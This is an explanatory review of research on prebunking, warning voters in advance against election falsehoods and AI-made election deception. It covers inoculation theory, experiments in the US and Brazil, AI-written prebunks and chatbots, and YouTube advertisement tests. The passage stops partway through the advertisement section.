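# Prebunking against AI-generated election deception and how long its protection lasts

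## What is prebunking, and how is its effect measured?

Prebunking means warning people about a falsehood, or a method of manipulation, and answering it before they encounter it. Debunking means correcting a claim after people have seen it. Researchers became interested in prebunking because debunking has two persistent weaknesses. People often keep relying on a false claim even after they accept the correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect, and many corrections never reach the people who believed the claim. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) gave both reasons in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, their review of the evidence for the American Psychological Association.

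Elections seem well suited to prebunking because everyone knows the date and similar rumours return each cycle. *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) lists election cycles among the times when communicators can anticipate falsehoods. The University of Cambridge, the BBC's international charity and Jigsaw, a team at Google, produced the guide together.

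AI-made election deception comes in four main kinds:

- A deepfake of a public figure is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or audio in which a real candidate or official says or does something that never happened.
- A fabricated notice is a fake official message about when, where, how or whether a person can vote.
- Fabricated evidence of fraud is AI-made footage, pictures or documents of cheating that did not take place, such as a video of a poll worker burning ballots.
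- Personalised or mass-produced persuasion is text or conversation that AI turns out in bulk, or adapts to what the sender knows about the recipient.

Most of the evidence on prebunking comes from tests against ordinary misinformation, and the theory behind it is older than the internet.

### McGuire's vaccine

In 1953, at the end of the Korean War, 21 captured American soldiers chose to go to China instead of home, and many Americans concluded that the Chinese army had brainwashed them. The fear had little basis. By a Boston Review essay's count, the 21 were about half a percent of the prisoners, and many of them probably feared a court-martial. But the panic led a young social psychologist, William McGuire, to look for a defence. He compared propaganda to a virus, for which treatment after infection can help but vaccination beforehand is better.

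McGuire's inoculation theory holds that exposing people to a weakened version of a misleading argument, along with its refutation, builds resistance to the full argument. McGuire reasoned that people tend to protect their beliefs by avoiding counterarguments, so they feel certain of beliefs that nobody around them disputes but are unprepared to defend them. He compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment.

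*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) describes one of the first tests. McGuire gave 168 students at the University of Illinois short essays on four health truisms, beliefs so widespread that hardly anyone questions them, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Some essays gave a supportive defence, two reasons why the belief was right. Others gave a refutational defence, which raised two objections (for instance, that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities) and refuted each one. The attack was a separate essay of about 600 words that argued against the belief in an authoritative tone. Afterwards the students marked their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale.

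Belief averaged 12.44 among students who read nothing and 9.94 among those who read only the attack. Supportive reading before the attack barely helped, leaving the average near 10.5. Refuting the same objections that the attack later used kept it at 12.16. When the attack raised new objections, refutation alone did not help (9.96), and only refutation combined with supporting reasons kept the average higher, at about 11.5.

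Two findings complicate the vaccine analogy. In this experiment, refutation worked as well after the attack as before it, so debunking matched prebunking, though McGuire suspected that fitting everything into one two-hour session had hidden a difference. In two companion experiments, which left two days or a week between defence and attack, refutation alone did protect against new objections. McGuire's explanation was that people who learn that a belief is open to attack need time to find reasons for it, and that their motivation to do so then decays. If so, protection should first grow and later fade.

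McGuire also doubted that the findings would carry over to beliefs people already know to be controversial. People who expect an argument are readier to use supporting reasons, and may even avoid a message that raises the other side's best points. This matters for elections because years of fraud claims have made "the votes are counted accurately" controversial, though it was perhaps once a truism in many democracies. "My polling place is where it was last time" is still a truism. Hardly anyone has thought about how to defend it, so by McGuire's reasoning it is both easy to attack and a good candidate for inoculation.

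The basic effect has been replicated. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis's first inoculation experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. The attack came two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by 2.22 points among students who had read nothing, by 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons and by 1.40 among those who had read a refutation. Inoculation therefore reduced the fall by a little over a third. But the inoculated students also started slightly lower, since reading even a refuted objection seems to have weakened their belief, and their final belief was only 0.6 points higher than that of students with no defence.

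A second problem in the replication was that undisputed beliefs are harder to find than they were in 1961. In a pilot, McGuire's old truisms averaged between 6.25 and 11.73 on the 15-point scale, below the 13 that the researchers required.

### One prebunk, taken apart

Modern prebunks use a shorter version of McGuire's structure. In the following invented example, the elections office of Alder County prebunks a text message falsely claiming that a polling place has moved.

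| What the voter reads | Component |
|---|---|
| "Before election day, someone may send you a false message about where to vote." | Forewarning |
| "It may look like this: 'Alder County Elections: your polling place has moved to Pine Street Gym.'" | Weakened dose |
| "There is no Pine Street Gym. We never announce a move by text. We post a letter to every voter it affects." | Refutation |
| "To check your polling place, call the number on your voter card." | Supporting information |

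The forewarning tells people that someone may try to mislead them. It is meant to produce what inoculation researchers call threat, the recipient's sense that a belief is vulnerable and worth guarding. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) treats threat as an effect on the reader and a forewarning as only one way to cause it, since seeing a counterargument can be enough. Alder County could therefore drop its first line and still have an inoculation, though probably a weaker one, because when a message contains both parts, most of the threat comes from the forewarning. Frightening people further seems pointless, because there appears to be a threshold beyond which more threat does not increase resistance.

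The weakened dose, or microdose, is a harmless sample of the deception. The reader of Alder County's sample already knows it is false, and Pine Street Gym does not exist, so a voter who skims the message and remembers only the quotation cannot go to the wrong building. This caution is needed because repetition makes a statement feel truer, even one people know is false. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore advise communicators to repeat a falsehood briefly and give the correction more prominence.

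The refutation explains why the message is false, rather than only telling voters not to believe it. It also has to be true, so a county that does text its voters about moves cannot use this refutation.

The last line corresponds to McGuire's supportive defence, which many prebunks leave out. It helps when the fake that voters encounter differs from the sample. If the false message comes by phone, or tells voters that they are no longer on the roll, the refutation about text messages no longer applies, but voters can still use the number on their voter card.

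Some people use "prebunking" more loosely for any advance warning or label, including ones with no refutation, according to *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026). Results from testing a label are weak evidence about the effect of a full prebunk.

### Claims, techniques and formats

Alder County's message is a claim-specific prebunk: it answers one expected falsehood. A technique prebunk teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation, whatever the subject. Against the same text message it might read: "Scammers copy the name of an office you trust and hurry you, so that you act before you check." (Researchers often speak of "issue-based" prebunks, a term that covers answers to single claims and to broader narratives.)

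Researchers began to focus in earnest on prebunking misleading techniques in the 2010s. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, exposed the misleading forms of argument behind misinformation about climate change, whereas earlier work had mostly answered an argument's content. Focusing on techniques was attractive because it could work at scale, while nobody can write a separate prebunk for every rumour.

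The writer of a claim-specific prebunk must know in advance roughly what the falsehood will assert. This is feasible months ahead for fabricated notices, because there are only so many ways to lie about when, where, how and whether to vote. Alder County, for instance, did not need to guess which polling place a liar would pick. It is close to impossible for a deepfake of a candidate, since the words could be anything. The writer of a technique prebunk doesn't need to know the content, but must guess the method correctly, and people who receive the fake must be able to see that method in it. A lesson about outrage and fearmongering, for example, does not help against a polite, dull, well-formatted notice.

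Boston Review published the sharpest version of this objection in an essay on van der Linden's book *Foolproof*: "there are no intrinsic differences between true and false claims". Reliable sources also appeal to emotion and attack their opponents' credibility, and some conspiracies are real. Effective deception hides its method, as when a propagandist reports only the true stories that support their case. The objection does not apply to claim-specific prebunks, which give people facts about the world, but it does mean that a technique prebunk can at best teach people when to check a claim.

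Fransen and colleagues raise a more technical doubt, which is that teaching someone to spot manipulation is a different process from McGuire's treatment. His treatment always concerned the same topic as the attack, and it worked by making people strengthen their own belief. A person taught to spot manipulation may recognise a message as manipulative and still change their belief. Technique prebunks are called inoculation, but not all of the evidence for inoculation applies to them. Harjani and colleagues describe a trade-off between depth and breadth, in which claim-specific and narrative prebunks are likely to protect more deeply on their own subject, while technique prebunks reach across many subjects. McGuire's results for refuted and fresh objections were an early sign of this trade-off.

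Prebunks also differ in format. People only read or watch a passive prebunk, such as a text, an infographic or a video, while an active one requires them to do something. The standard example of an active prebunk is the browser game *Bad News*, in which players act as producers of fake news and practise six common tricks, including impersonation. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) studied this game. A chatbot that discusses a rumour with a voter is also active. Active formats are usually expected to have larger and longer-lasting effects, but to be completed by fewer people. The makers of a video or game must choose its examples before release, while a chatbot can respond to a rumour its makers never thought of, provided they have given it accurate facts about the election.

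### What studies count as success

"Prebunking works" can mean at least six things, depending on what the researchers measured. From the weakest evidence of protecting an election to the strongest, they are:

1. **Recognising a technique.** People see a post and name the trick in it. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, used one made-up headline and a poll with two possible answers on Instagram. They call identification only a first step towards resistance.
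2. **Rating credibility.** People score posts or headlines, often from 1 ("not at all reliable") to 7 ("very reliable"). When researchers write that a prebunk reduced "susceptibility", this is usually the measure. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) defines the word that way.
3. **Stated willingness to share.** People say how likely they would be to pass a post on, or choose between "no", "maybe" and "yes".
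4. **Actual sharing.** Researchers count what people really post, which usually takes data that platforms are slow to hand over.
5. **Belief about elections.** People answer questions about the thing the deception is aimed at, such as whether officials will count the votes accurately.
6. **Voting.** Researchers find out whether people cast a ballot, from turnout records or at least from a survey after the election.

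Stated willingness to share is easy to measure but especially suspect, because people asked by a researcher whether they would spread a dubious story have an obvious reason to say no. *The (Mis)Information Game* calls it "inherently flawed" to infer real sharing from such answers. Some teams instead observe what people do in a simulated feed. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, participants scrolled through 30 posts, half of them genuine misinformation that fact-checkers had collected, and could share, comment on or report each one. Evidence on real sharing is scarce, and *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), which includes two field studies, is among the few attempts to measure it.

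An improvement on the first measures in this list may not lead to improvement on the later ones, for several reasons. People are prompted to look for a trick in a quiz but not in a social media feed. They also share things they don't believe, because a story is entertaining or because they expect approval, so getting better at spotting falsehoods may not change what they post. And only some of the people who learn to recognise a technique will ever encounter it. Suppose a video teaches 20 of every 100 viewers to spot fearmongering. If a quarter of those 20 later see a fearmongering post, and one in five of that quarter would otherwise have shared it, the video prevents one share per 100 viewers. These figures are invented, but this kind of shrinkage is to be expected.

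Van der Linden and colleagues, working mainly from health research, found that the effects of misinformation also shrink, from very large on beliefs to modest on attitudes and small on intentions. Few studies measure behaviour directly. If a false story rarely changes whether someone votes, a prebunk against it can prevent little harm to turnout, and a study would need an enormous sample to detect the difference. Fabricated voting notices are probably the exception, because believing them leads directly to action. A voter who believes that the polling place has moved goes to the wrong building. It would therefore be unwise to assume that results for partisan rumours apply to fake notices, or the reverse.

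When an outcome involves judging content, discernment is how well people tell true or fair content from false or manipulative content, and response bias is a general tendency to call everything false or everything true. A study that shows people only fakes cannot separate the two, because people will mark the items as false whether they have become better at spotting fakes or just more suspicious. This matters in an election because polling places do sometimes move, and a voter who has only become more suspicious will dismiss the county's genuine letter about a move as well as a forged text.

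## Does telling voters in advance how elections are run and secured work?

Telling voters in advance how elections are run and secured makes them less likely to believe specific false claims about fraud, for at least a week or so. Researchers tested this in randomised experiments in the United States and Brazil, using short accounts of how officials check ballots, voter rolls and voting machines. Readers' general trust in elections rose by much less, and researchers could seldom detect the rise when they went back to the same people later. These experiments dealt with ordinary rumours of fraud or, in one case, a slow vote count. None used a deepfake or a fabricated notice.

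In recent research, people usually shift their beliefs towards the evidence. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) contrasts this with older work in psychology and political science, which held that facts rarely change political attitudes because people reason towards the conclusion that suits their side.

### Procedures or fellow partisans

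Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, compared two kinds of message. Their first experiment ran from 18 October to 7 November 2022, just before the US midterm elections, with 3,772 members of YouGov's online polling panel. One group read a prebunk, which consisted of an introductory article headed "Beware of False Rumors You May Hear about the 2022 Election" and four short articles on how officials protect mail ballots and drop boxes, test voting machines and maintain voter rolls. The researchers adapted these from "Rumor vs. Reality", a web page of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that then helped states secure their elections. Each article paired a rumour, marked with a red cross, with the reality, marked with a green tick, so readers saw a weakened form of the misinformation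 along with its refutation. Each also began by warning that "politically-motivated groups are using misleading tactics to confuse voters".

A second group read corrections from people who were credible because they spoke against their own side's interest. These were Republican judges who rejected Donald Trump's lawsuits over the 2020 election, Trump's attorney general, and Republican governors who certified Joe Biden's wins. A placebo group read about cooking sauces and hiking.

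Both messages worked immediately. In the placebo group, 71.8% said that Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 75.4% of those who read the prebunk and 76.1% of those who read the Republicans' statements. Among Republican participants, the shares were 32.5%, 38.5% and 43.8%, so the Republicans' statements raised the share nearly twice as much as the prebunk did. The prebunk was better at lowering people's estimates of how much fraud took place in 2020. The two messages did about equally well on the other four outcomes.

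These averages probably understate the change among people who had doubts, because many participants' answers could not become more favourable. Before reading anything, 61% already gave the most favourable answer about Biden's victory.

The prebunk was about the 2022 election but also changed beliefs about the 2020 election. This makes sense because an explanation of how drop boxes work applies to any election that uses them, while a governor's endorsement of a result applies only to that result.

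Carey and colleagues describe the prebunk's effects as somewhat more durable, but the evidence for this is thin. They surveyed the panel again in December, when 77% took part, and in January, when 54% did. The effects of the Republicans' statements had mostly become undetectable, while the prebunk group still gave lower estimates of fraud on some questions. However, neither message's later effects differed measurably from its original ones. One of the prebunk's later effects, on how many House seats people thought fraud had decided, had not been significant in the first survey, so it looks more like noise than lasting protection.

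The experiment may also not have tested prebunking in the strict sense. For ethical reasons, the researchers showed nobody an uncorrected false claim, and they assumed that nearly all participants had already heard false claims. The experiment therefore measured how well an explanation corrects the beliefs of people who had been hearing fraud claims for two years, rather than whether it helps them resist a new one.

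### Where Brazil differed

The second experiment took place in Brazil from 24 to 28 February 2023, about seven weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. The 2,949 participants came from the survey company Netquest's online panel. The prebunk used material from Brazil's Superior Electoral Court on software reviews, protection against hackers, the work of poll staff and audits of the count. The credible sources included Bolsonaro's eldest son, allies in the legislature and a former minister. Because time was short, the researchers filled the fourth slot with neutral international observers.

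In Brazil, the prebunk worked better overall than the allies' statements. It raised confidence in the 2022 election and the upcoming 2026 one, lowered estimates of fraud in both, and made people better at telling true statements about the voting system from false ones. The allies' statements raised confidence about as much on the simplest measure. In the placebo group, 56.6% had confidence in the 2022 count, compared with 63.4% after the prebunk and 64.2% after the allies' statements. But the allies' statements did not change beliefs about how common fraud was, and they did little to reduce belief in specific falsehoods. The share who believed the false statements was 29.4% in the placebo group, 27.3% after the allies' statements and 23.6% after the prebunk.

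Carey and colleagues suggest that the difference came from timing. By late 2022 the American statements drew on finished court cases and a detailed report by senior Republicans, while the Brazilian ones were mostly remarks from the days and weeks after the vote. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because the two experiments also differed in country, sample and source material.

Among the third of Brazilian participants who felt warmest towards Bolsonaro, confidence in the 2022 count rose from 20.0% to about 28% after either message. This is one of the more encouraging results in the literature, because these people had just lost an election and had heard their leader attack the voting machines for months. (The paper also gives figures for this group's belief in false statements, but they run the opposite way to the sentence that introduces them, so they are best ignored.)

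The true and false statements in the quiz closely matched what the prebunk group had just read, so the quiz was partly a test of memory. But it does address the worry about response bias, because participants rated the true statements as more accurate and the false ones as less accurate.

### Does the warning add anything?

Under the theory described earlier, the forewarning should matter. Carey and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, from 21 to 30 January 2023, with the 2,030 people who remained in their American panel. They used new myths from the CISA page and randomly assigned people to receive the full prebunk, the prebunk without its introductory article and forewarning, or a placebo.

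| | Placebo | Prebunk with forewarning | Prebunk without forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the false statements, all participants | 19.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Believed the false statements, Republicans | 41.3% | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| Had confidence in the 2022 count | 86.8% | 87.1% | 86.8% |
| Had confidence in the 2024 count | 84.5% | 86.4% | 85.5% |

Both versions cut false beliefs by more than a third, so the facts were enough without the forewarning. The evidence doesn't show that the forewarning does harm for participants as a whole. With roughly 680 people in each group, the 1.7-point gap between the versions is about one standard error, and chance could easily have produced it. On the finer scales for confidence and fraud, the version without a forewarning had a significant effect on five of six outcomes, and the version with a forewarning had no significant effects. But when compared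 directly, the two versions differed significantly on only one outcome.

Republicans may be an exception. In an exploratory analysis, the forewarning made the prebunk measurably less effective at reducing their false beliefs. Carey and colleagues suspect that it reminded them of fact-checkers, whom most Republicans regard as biased. The wording may also have contributed, since a Republican could fairly read "politically-motivated groups" as an accusation against their own party. A plainer warning that doesn't suggest who is responsible, like Alder County's "someone may send you a false message about where to vote", might not have this effect.

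Removing the forewarning did not weaken the prebunk, and inoculation theory only partly explains this. Both versions still showed readers the rumour with its red cross, and on Compton's account that weakened dose can be enough. But if the forewarning produces most of the threat, as Compton also reports, removing it should have weakened the prebunk.

In *The Effect of Voter and Election Fraud Misperceptions on U.S. Election Legitimacy*, a report to the project's funder, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues add that this may reassure administrators who want to stay out of politics, because they can explain their procedures without mentioning anyone's attempts to mislead. The same reasoning doesn't apply to fabricated notices, though. A voter who learns how drop boxes work has a reason to disbelieve a rumour about them, even without a warning. But to guard against a fake text about a polling place,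 it also helps voters to know that such texts may arrive.

### When the trouble starts with a true fact

Rumours of fraud often start from real events, such as slow counting. Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024), in *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, tested a 40-second video that Arizona's Secretary of State had made for the 2022 primaries to tell voters that accurate results take time. In spring 2023 they recruited nearly 10,000 Americans online, most from outside Arizona, and showed the video to a random half. They then told everyone that the Democrat had won Arizona's 2022 election for governor. They also told a random half of all participants, truthfully, that news agencies had taken six days to call the race.

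| Trusted Arizona's elections "some" or "a lot" | Not told of the delay | Told of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Video | 69.1% | 64.1% |

News of a delay lowered trust by 6.5 points, even though nobody in the experiment alleged fraud. Trust fell by 9.6 points among Republicans and 3.6 among Democrats. This suggests that people explain the delay with stories they already know.

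The video recovered about four of the 6.5 points of trust lost, as Lockhart and colleagues report in their results, although they write in the abstract that it "more than makes up" for the loss. More importantly, they found no evidence that the video changed how people reacted to the delay, which lowered trust by 5.0 points among those who had seen the video and 6.5 points among those who had not. The video seems to have raised trust a little whether or not people heard about a delay, which is useful to an election office but isn't immunity in McGuire's sense. Most of the gain came from Republicans, whose trust rose by 7.5 points.

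Lockhart and colleagues considered the out-of-state sample a hard test because they thought opinions about another state's elections were harder to change. It could equally have been an easy test, because most participants had no stake in a race that had ended months before. They measured trust only once, right after the video.

### Prebunks that AI writes

Carey's team took its text from a government website, and Arizona's officials made a video about a problem they expected. Neither approach helps much when a new rumour appears two days before voting starts. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) asked in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* whether a language model could write the prebunking messages.

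The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet an article promoting a rumour, facts from the CISA page, and instructions to produce a forewarning, a short weakened dose of the rumour and a refutation. They revised the instructions using one rumour, widespread voter fraud, until the generated article needed no more edits. They then reused the instructions for four others: bloated voter rolls, hacked machines, suspicious shifts in the count after election night (the "blue shift"), and faulty or insecure voting equipment. The resulting articles were also partly technique prebunks, since they told readers to be wary of emotional language and anonymous sources.

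The experiment ran from 7 to 14 August 2024 with 4,293 registered voters. Each participant read either a prebunk or an article about remote work, and then a lightly edited Breitbart article promoting the rumour being tested. This design is much closer to McGuire's than Carey's experiments were, because participants read real misinformation after the prebunk.

After the attack, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who had not been prebunked, and slipped from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had. Most of the prebunk's benefit therefore came from preventing a rise in belief. The benefit was clearest for voter rolls, where the Breitbart article raised belief by one point among unprotected readers and by 0.05 among protected ones. The blue-shift article did not persuade unprotected readers, so the prebunk against it had no effect.

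*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tested prebunks on 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election. Of these voters, 4,385 answered a second survey between 11 and 15 November. The rumours were about non-citizens voting in Arizona and Nevada, and about dead or impossibly old people on the voter rolls. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prebunks. About one participant in nine read them as articles, and the rest discussed the same material with a chatbot. Everyone then read two real published articles that made the false claims.

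| Effect of the prebunk, in points on a 0–10 scale | August 2024, articles | October–November 2024, mostly chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour, straight after | about −0.5 | −0.32 |
| Belief in the rumour, second survey | smaller, still significant | −0.20 |
| Confidence in the national count, straight after | +0.19 | +0.16 |
| Confidence in the national count, second survey | not significant | +0.08, not significant |

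An effect of a third to a half of a point is small for people who have just read a rebuttal. But it was similar for Democrats, independents and Republicans, and neither experiment found that prebunks made any party's supporters believe the rumours more.

Articles seemed to reduce belief in rumours more than chatbots did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In their simplest model, articles lowered belief by 0.66 points and chatbots by 0.29, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance because so few people got the articles. Confidence in the national count rose more with chatbots (0.20) than with articles (0.02), though this difference could also be due to chance.

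One reason for the chatbots' weak results is that 31% of the people sent to a chatbot wrote fewer than three messages. Excluding these people, and those who clicked through the articles in under five seconds, raises the overall effect on rumour belief from 0.32 to 0.46 points. The larger figure may be too high, because people abandoned the prebunking chatbot slightly more often than the placebo one, and those who left may have disliked what they were reading. On this evidence, an election office has no reason to build a chatbot just to rebut a rumour it could rebut on a web page.

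Belief in rumours on the other topic, which participants' prebunk had not covered, fell by 0.48 points and was still 0.44 points lower after the election. Oddly, belief in the untreated rumour fell more than belief in the treated one, perhaps partly because participants had just read two articles promoting the treated rumour and none promoting the other. Linegar and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of broad resistance. But rumours about non-citizens and dead people on the rolls are closely related, and the same facts about how officials clean the rolls answer both. A rumour about hacked machines would have been a better test of broad resistance.

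### Why trust moved less, and what the result of the election did to it

Neither experiment had a lasting effect on trust, and in August the prebunk only reduced the immediate loss of confidence. After the Breitbart article, confidence in the national count fell from 6.62 to 6.25 without a prebunk and from 6.69 to 6.52 with one. The abstract of the later journal version, which WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation* reproduces, is more modest than the 2024 paper and describes prebunks that "modestly offset declines".

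The result of an election affects voters' trust much more than any prebunk in these experiments did. People whose side has won become more confident that the count was honest, and people whose side has lost often become less so, which political scientists call the winner effect. Carey and colleagues cite the 2020 election, when confidence in the national count rose from 61% to 88% among Trump's opponents and fell from 56% to 28% among his supporters.

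The effect reversed when Trump won in November 2024. After adjusting for people's earlier confidence and other traits, Linegar and colleagues found that Republicans were 0.18 points less confident than Democrats just before the election and 0.82 points more confident afterwards. That one-point swing is about six times the prebunk's immediate effect.

It is less obvious why this hid the prebunk's effect, since the prebunked and placebo groups both learned who had won. Most likely, the result gave many doubters in the placebo group a much better reason to trust the count than an article about voter rolls could, so they caught up. The swings also made people's answers more variable, which makes a small difference harder to detect. Rumour beliefs changed less, presumably because people can't tell from the winner's name whether dead people are on New Mexico's voter rolls.

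But the winner effect can't be the whole explanation. In the August experiment, the gain in trust had disappeared by the second survey, one to three weeks later and more than two months before anyone knew the result, so ordinary fading must account for some of the loss. The November estimate of 0.08 points (standard error 0.07) is also too imprecise to establish that anything was lost, because it is compatible with both no effect and the original 0.16.

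Trust was also easier to maintain after the November 2024 election because the side with the most doubts won. Had Trump lost, Republican confidence might have collapsed as it did in 2020, and the American experiments do not show whether a prebunk would still have worked. The closest evidence comes from Brazil, where a prebunk raised confidence among Bolsonaro's supporters by about eight points even though he had lost, but the researchers measured that gain within minutes.

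Trust in elections is also hard to change because it doesn't rest on any single rumour. After the 2022 midterms, Carey and colleagues ran an experiment on a claim by Kari Lake, the losing Republican candidate for governor of Arizona, that ballot-printing errors had happened only in conservative parts of Maricopa County. A correction sharply reduced belief in the claim and persuaded more people that Lake's opponent was the rightful winner, but it did not measurably change confidence in elections generally. Linegar and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that their prebunks raised confidence in the national count but not in the handling of people's own ballots or those of their county, where confidence tends to be higher anyway.

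*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* reports a substantial and lasting increase in Republicans' trust in elections. If other teams can reproduce this result, trust is easier to change than the experiments above suggest, and the content of the message may matter more than studies have shown so far.

### Checking what the AI wrote

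The 2024 paper offers weak evidence for its most eye-catching conclusion, that purely AI-written prebunks worked as well as ones that people had reviewed. Only one of the five articles, the one on voter fraud, went through human review, so the effect of review can't be separated from differences between the rumours. Each rumour had only a fifth of the sample, and the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. The comparison also concerns persuasion, and a prebunk can persuade people with a bad argument or a wrong number.

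The voter-fraud article describes the private review of Maricopa County's 2020 ballots by a company called Cyber Ninjas, which found 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump. The article gives these changes as 0.0017% of the votes, which is ten times too low, since 360 of 2.1 million ballots is about 0.017%. The discrepancy is tiny either way, but the mistake makes it look smaller, and someone could use that to discredit the office that published the article. This was the only article that human experts had reviewed. Its weakened dose of misinformation also names a real company, its chief executive and a real county, although the instructions called for general language there.

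The article on hacked machines, which no human had edited, has a subtler problem. One of its arguments is that large-scale tampering would show up as a mismatch with exit polls and pre-election surveys. But polls are often off by several points in honest elections, so a reader who accepted this argument would have reason to suspect hacking the next time the polls were wrong. The argument contains no figures to check, so catching the problem takes a reviewer who understands elections and polling.

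Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet are less likely to get a percentage wrong. But the researchers told the model in its background text that "all factual information provided in prebunks is carefully verified", and a prompt can't ensure that. Someone has to check the facts, and the time this takes reduces the speed that makes AI attractive for writing prebunks.

Chatbots are harder to check because they write a new reply for every voter. Linegar and colleagues limited the risk by splitting the work among three AI agents. One classified the user's message and watched for attempts to manipulate the bot, a second tracked the conversation's place in a fixed script, and a third wrote the reply from the approved articles and CISA's facts. The third could still draw on GPT-4o's general knowledge. The study's main results cover what voters believed afterwards and do not establish that everything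 the chatbot told them was true. An election office using a chatbot would need to read a sample of its conversations.

AI-written prebunks also depend on accurate source material. The team has released a public tool that drafts prebunks from trusted material and hopes election officials will use it, according to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*. But both Linegar experiments, like Carey's American ones, drew on the CISA page, which the Trump administration has since removed. In Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* (2025), the researchers suggest using the National Association of State Election Directors and the National Conference of State Legislatures instead. In the same article, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky raises a deeper objection, that the federal government no longer acts in good faith on elections. A prebunk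 about safeguards is accurate only while those safeguards exist, and voters have to believe the people describing them.

### From the survey to the voter

All of these results come from people who sign up to answer online surveys. Carey's first American sample leaned older and Democratic, and 89% of it passed both attention checks. The Brazilian sample was better educated, richer and whiter than Brazil's population. Weighting like YouGov's can correct for some of these differences, but survey volunteers are probably also more patient readers than most voters, which weighting can't correct.

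The experiments also made people pay more attention than any election office can. In Carey's American study, participants had to stay on an article for at least ten seconds, answer a question about it, and reread it if they got the answer wrong. The results therefore show the effect of the facts on people who have taken them in. Nathan Walter, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, told Scientific American that a single message may be no match for a steady diet of falsehoods: "Eating one protein shake doesn't counter all the cheeseburgers you had." Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist at Cornell University who also had no part in the study, called it a very strong set of experiments. Both can be right, because Pennycook was judging whether accurate information works and Walter was judging whether enough of it will reach people.

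Answers given a minute after a lesson may partly reflect what participants think the researchers want to hear. The second surveys reduce this concern because rumour beliefs were still lower a week or more later, when participants had less reason to please the researchers. None of the studies measured whether people shared a rumour, complained to an official or voted.

The largest gap is in the content, which consisted of written articles repeating years-old rumours that most participants had probably heard before. Results like these should carry over best to fabricated evidence of fraud, because a fake video of a poll worker burning ballots targets the same beliefs as the old rumours. Someone who knows that officials track mail ballots and reconcile the totals has a reason to doubt the video, although footage may well be harder to dismiss than a Breitbart article. Knowing how drop boxes work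 doesn't help against a deepfake of a candidate, because the question there is whether the candidate said those words.

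## Do prebunking videos work as advertisements on real platforms?

Prebunking videos that run as advertisements make viewers slightly better at naming a manipulation technique a day or two later. In a YouTube test published in 2022, the share of people who named the technique correctly was about 5 percentage points higher among those who saw a video than among those who did not. The difference was about 1.5 points around the European elections of 2024. A test on Instagram found a difference of 21 points, but its design probably inflated that figure. A test on X found no effect, but it had little chance of detecting one.

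All four tests used technique prebunks, not the accounts of election procedures that Carey and Linegar tested. Researchers measured the results with manipulative headlines they had written or, on X, with what people posted. None used a deepfake, a fabricated notice or personalised AI content, and none measured trust in elections or turnout.

Carey's survey participants had to stay on each article and answer a question about it, but most people skip or scroll past advertisements. A campaign's result therefore depends on both its lift and its exposure rate, the share of targeted people who saw the message.

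### YouTube: about five points within a day

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues worked with Jigsaw to make five animated videos of about a minute and a half each. Each video warned viewers that someone might try to manipulate them, explained one manipulation technique and gave harmless, funny examples. One example came from the cartoon series *Family Guy*.

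The researchers first tested the videos on 6,464 Americans in online experiments. Two of the videos, on emotionally manipulative language and on false dichotomies (pretending there are only two choices), improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.49 and 0.68 standard deviations respectively. They improved people's stated decisions about what to share by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

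YouTube then showed these two videos for 15 days as skippable advertisements before other videos, to American adults who had recently watched something about politics or news. The advertisements reached about 5.4 million people, of whom 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, a random 30% of those viewers got one question asking which technique, if any, a made-up headline used. One headline claimed that we must either improve schools or deal with street crime. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos.

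Viewers gave the right answer about 5 percentage points more often, typically 18 hours after watching. The overall effect was 0.09 on Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions. An h of 0.10 is roughly 5 points when about half of people answer correctly. The researchers had set 0.10 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so the result fell just short. The false-dichotomy video had a larger effect (0.13) than the emotional-language video (0.05, or 2 to 3 points).

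The choice of headline mattered even more than the choice of video. The effect was 0.21 for the headline about schools and crime, and 0.01 for one about an airline's heartwarming gesture to its passengers. A campaign evaluated with one headline could therefore look excellent or useless depending on the headline chosen.

The test had no neutral headlines because every extra question cost money, so it is unclear whether viewers became better at recognising manipulation or just more inclined to see it, even where there was none.

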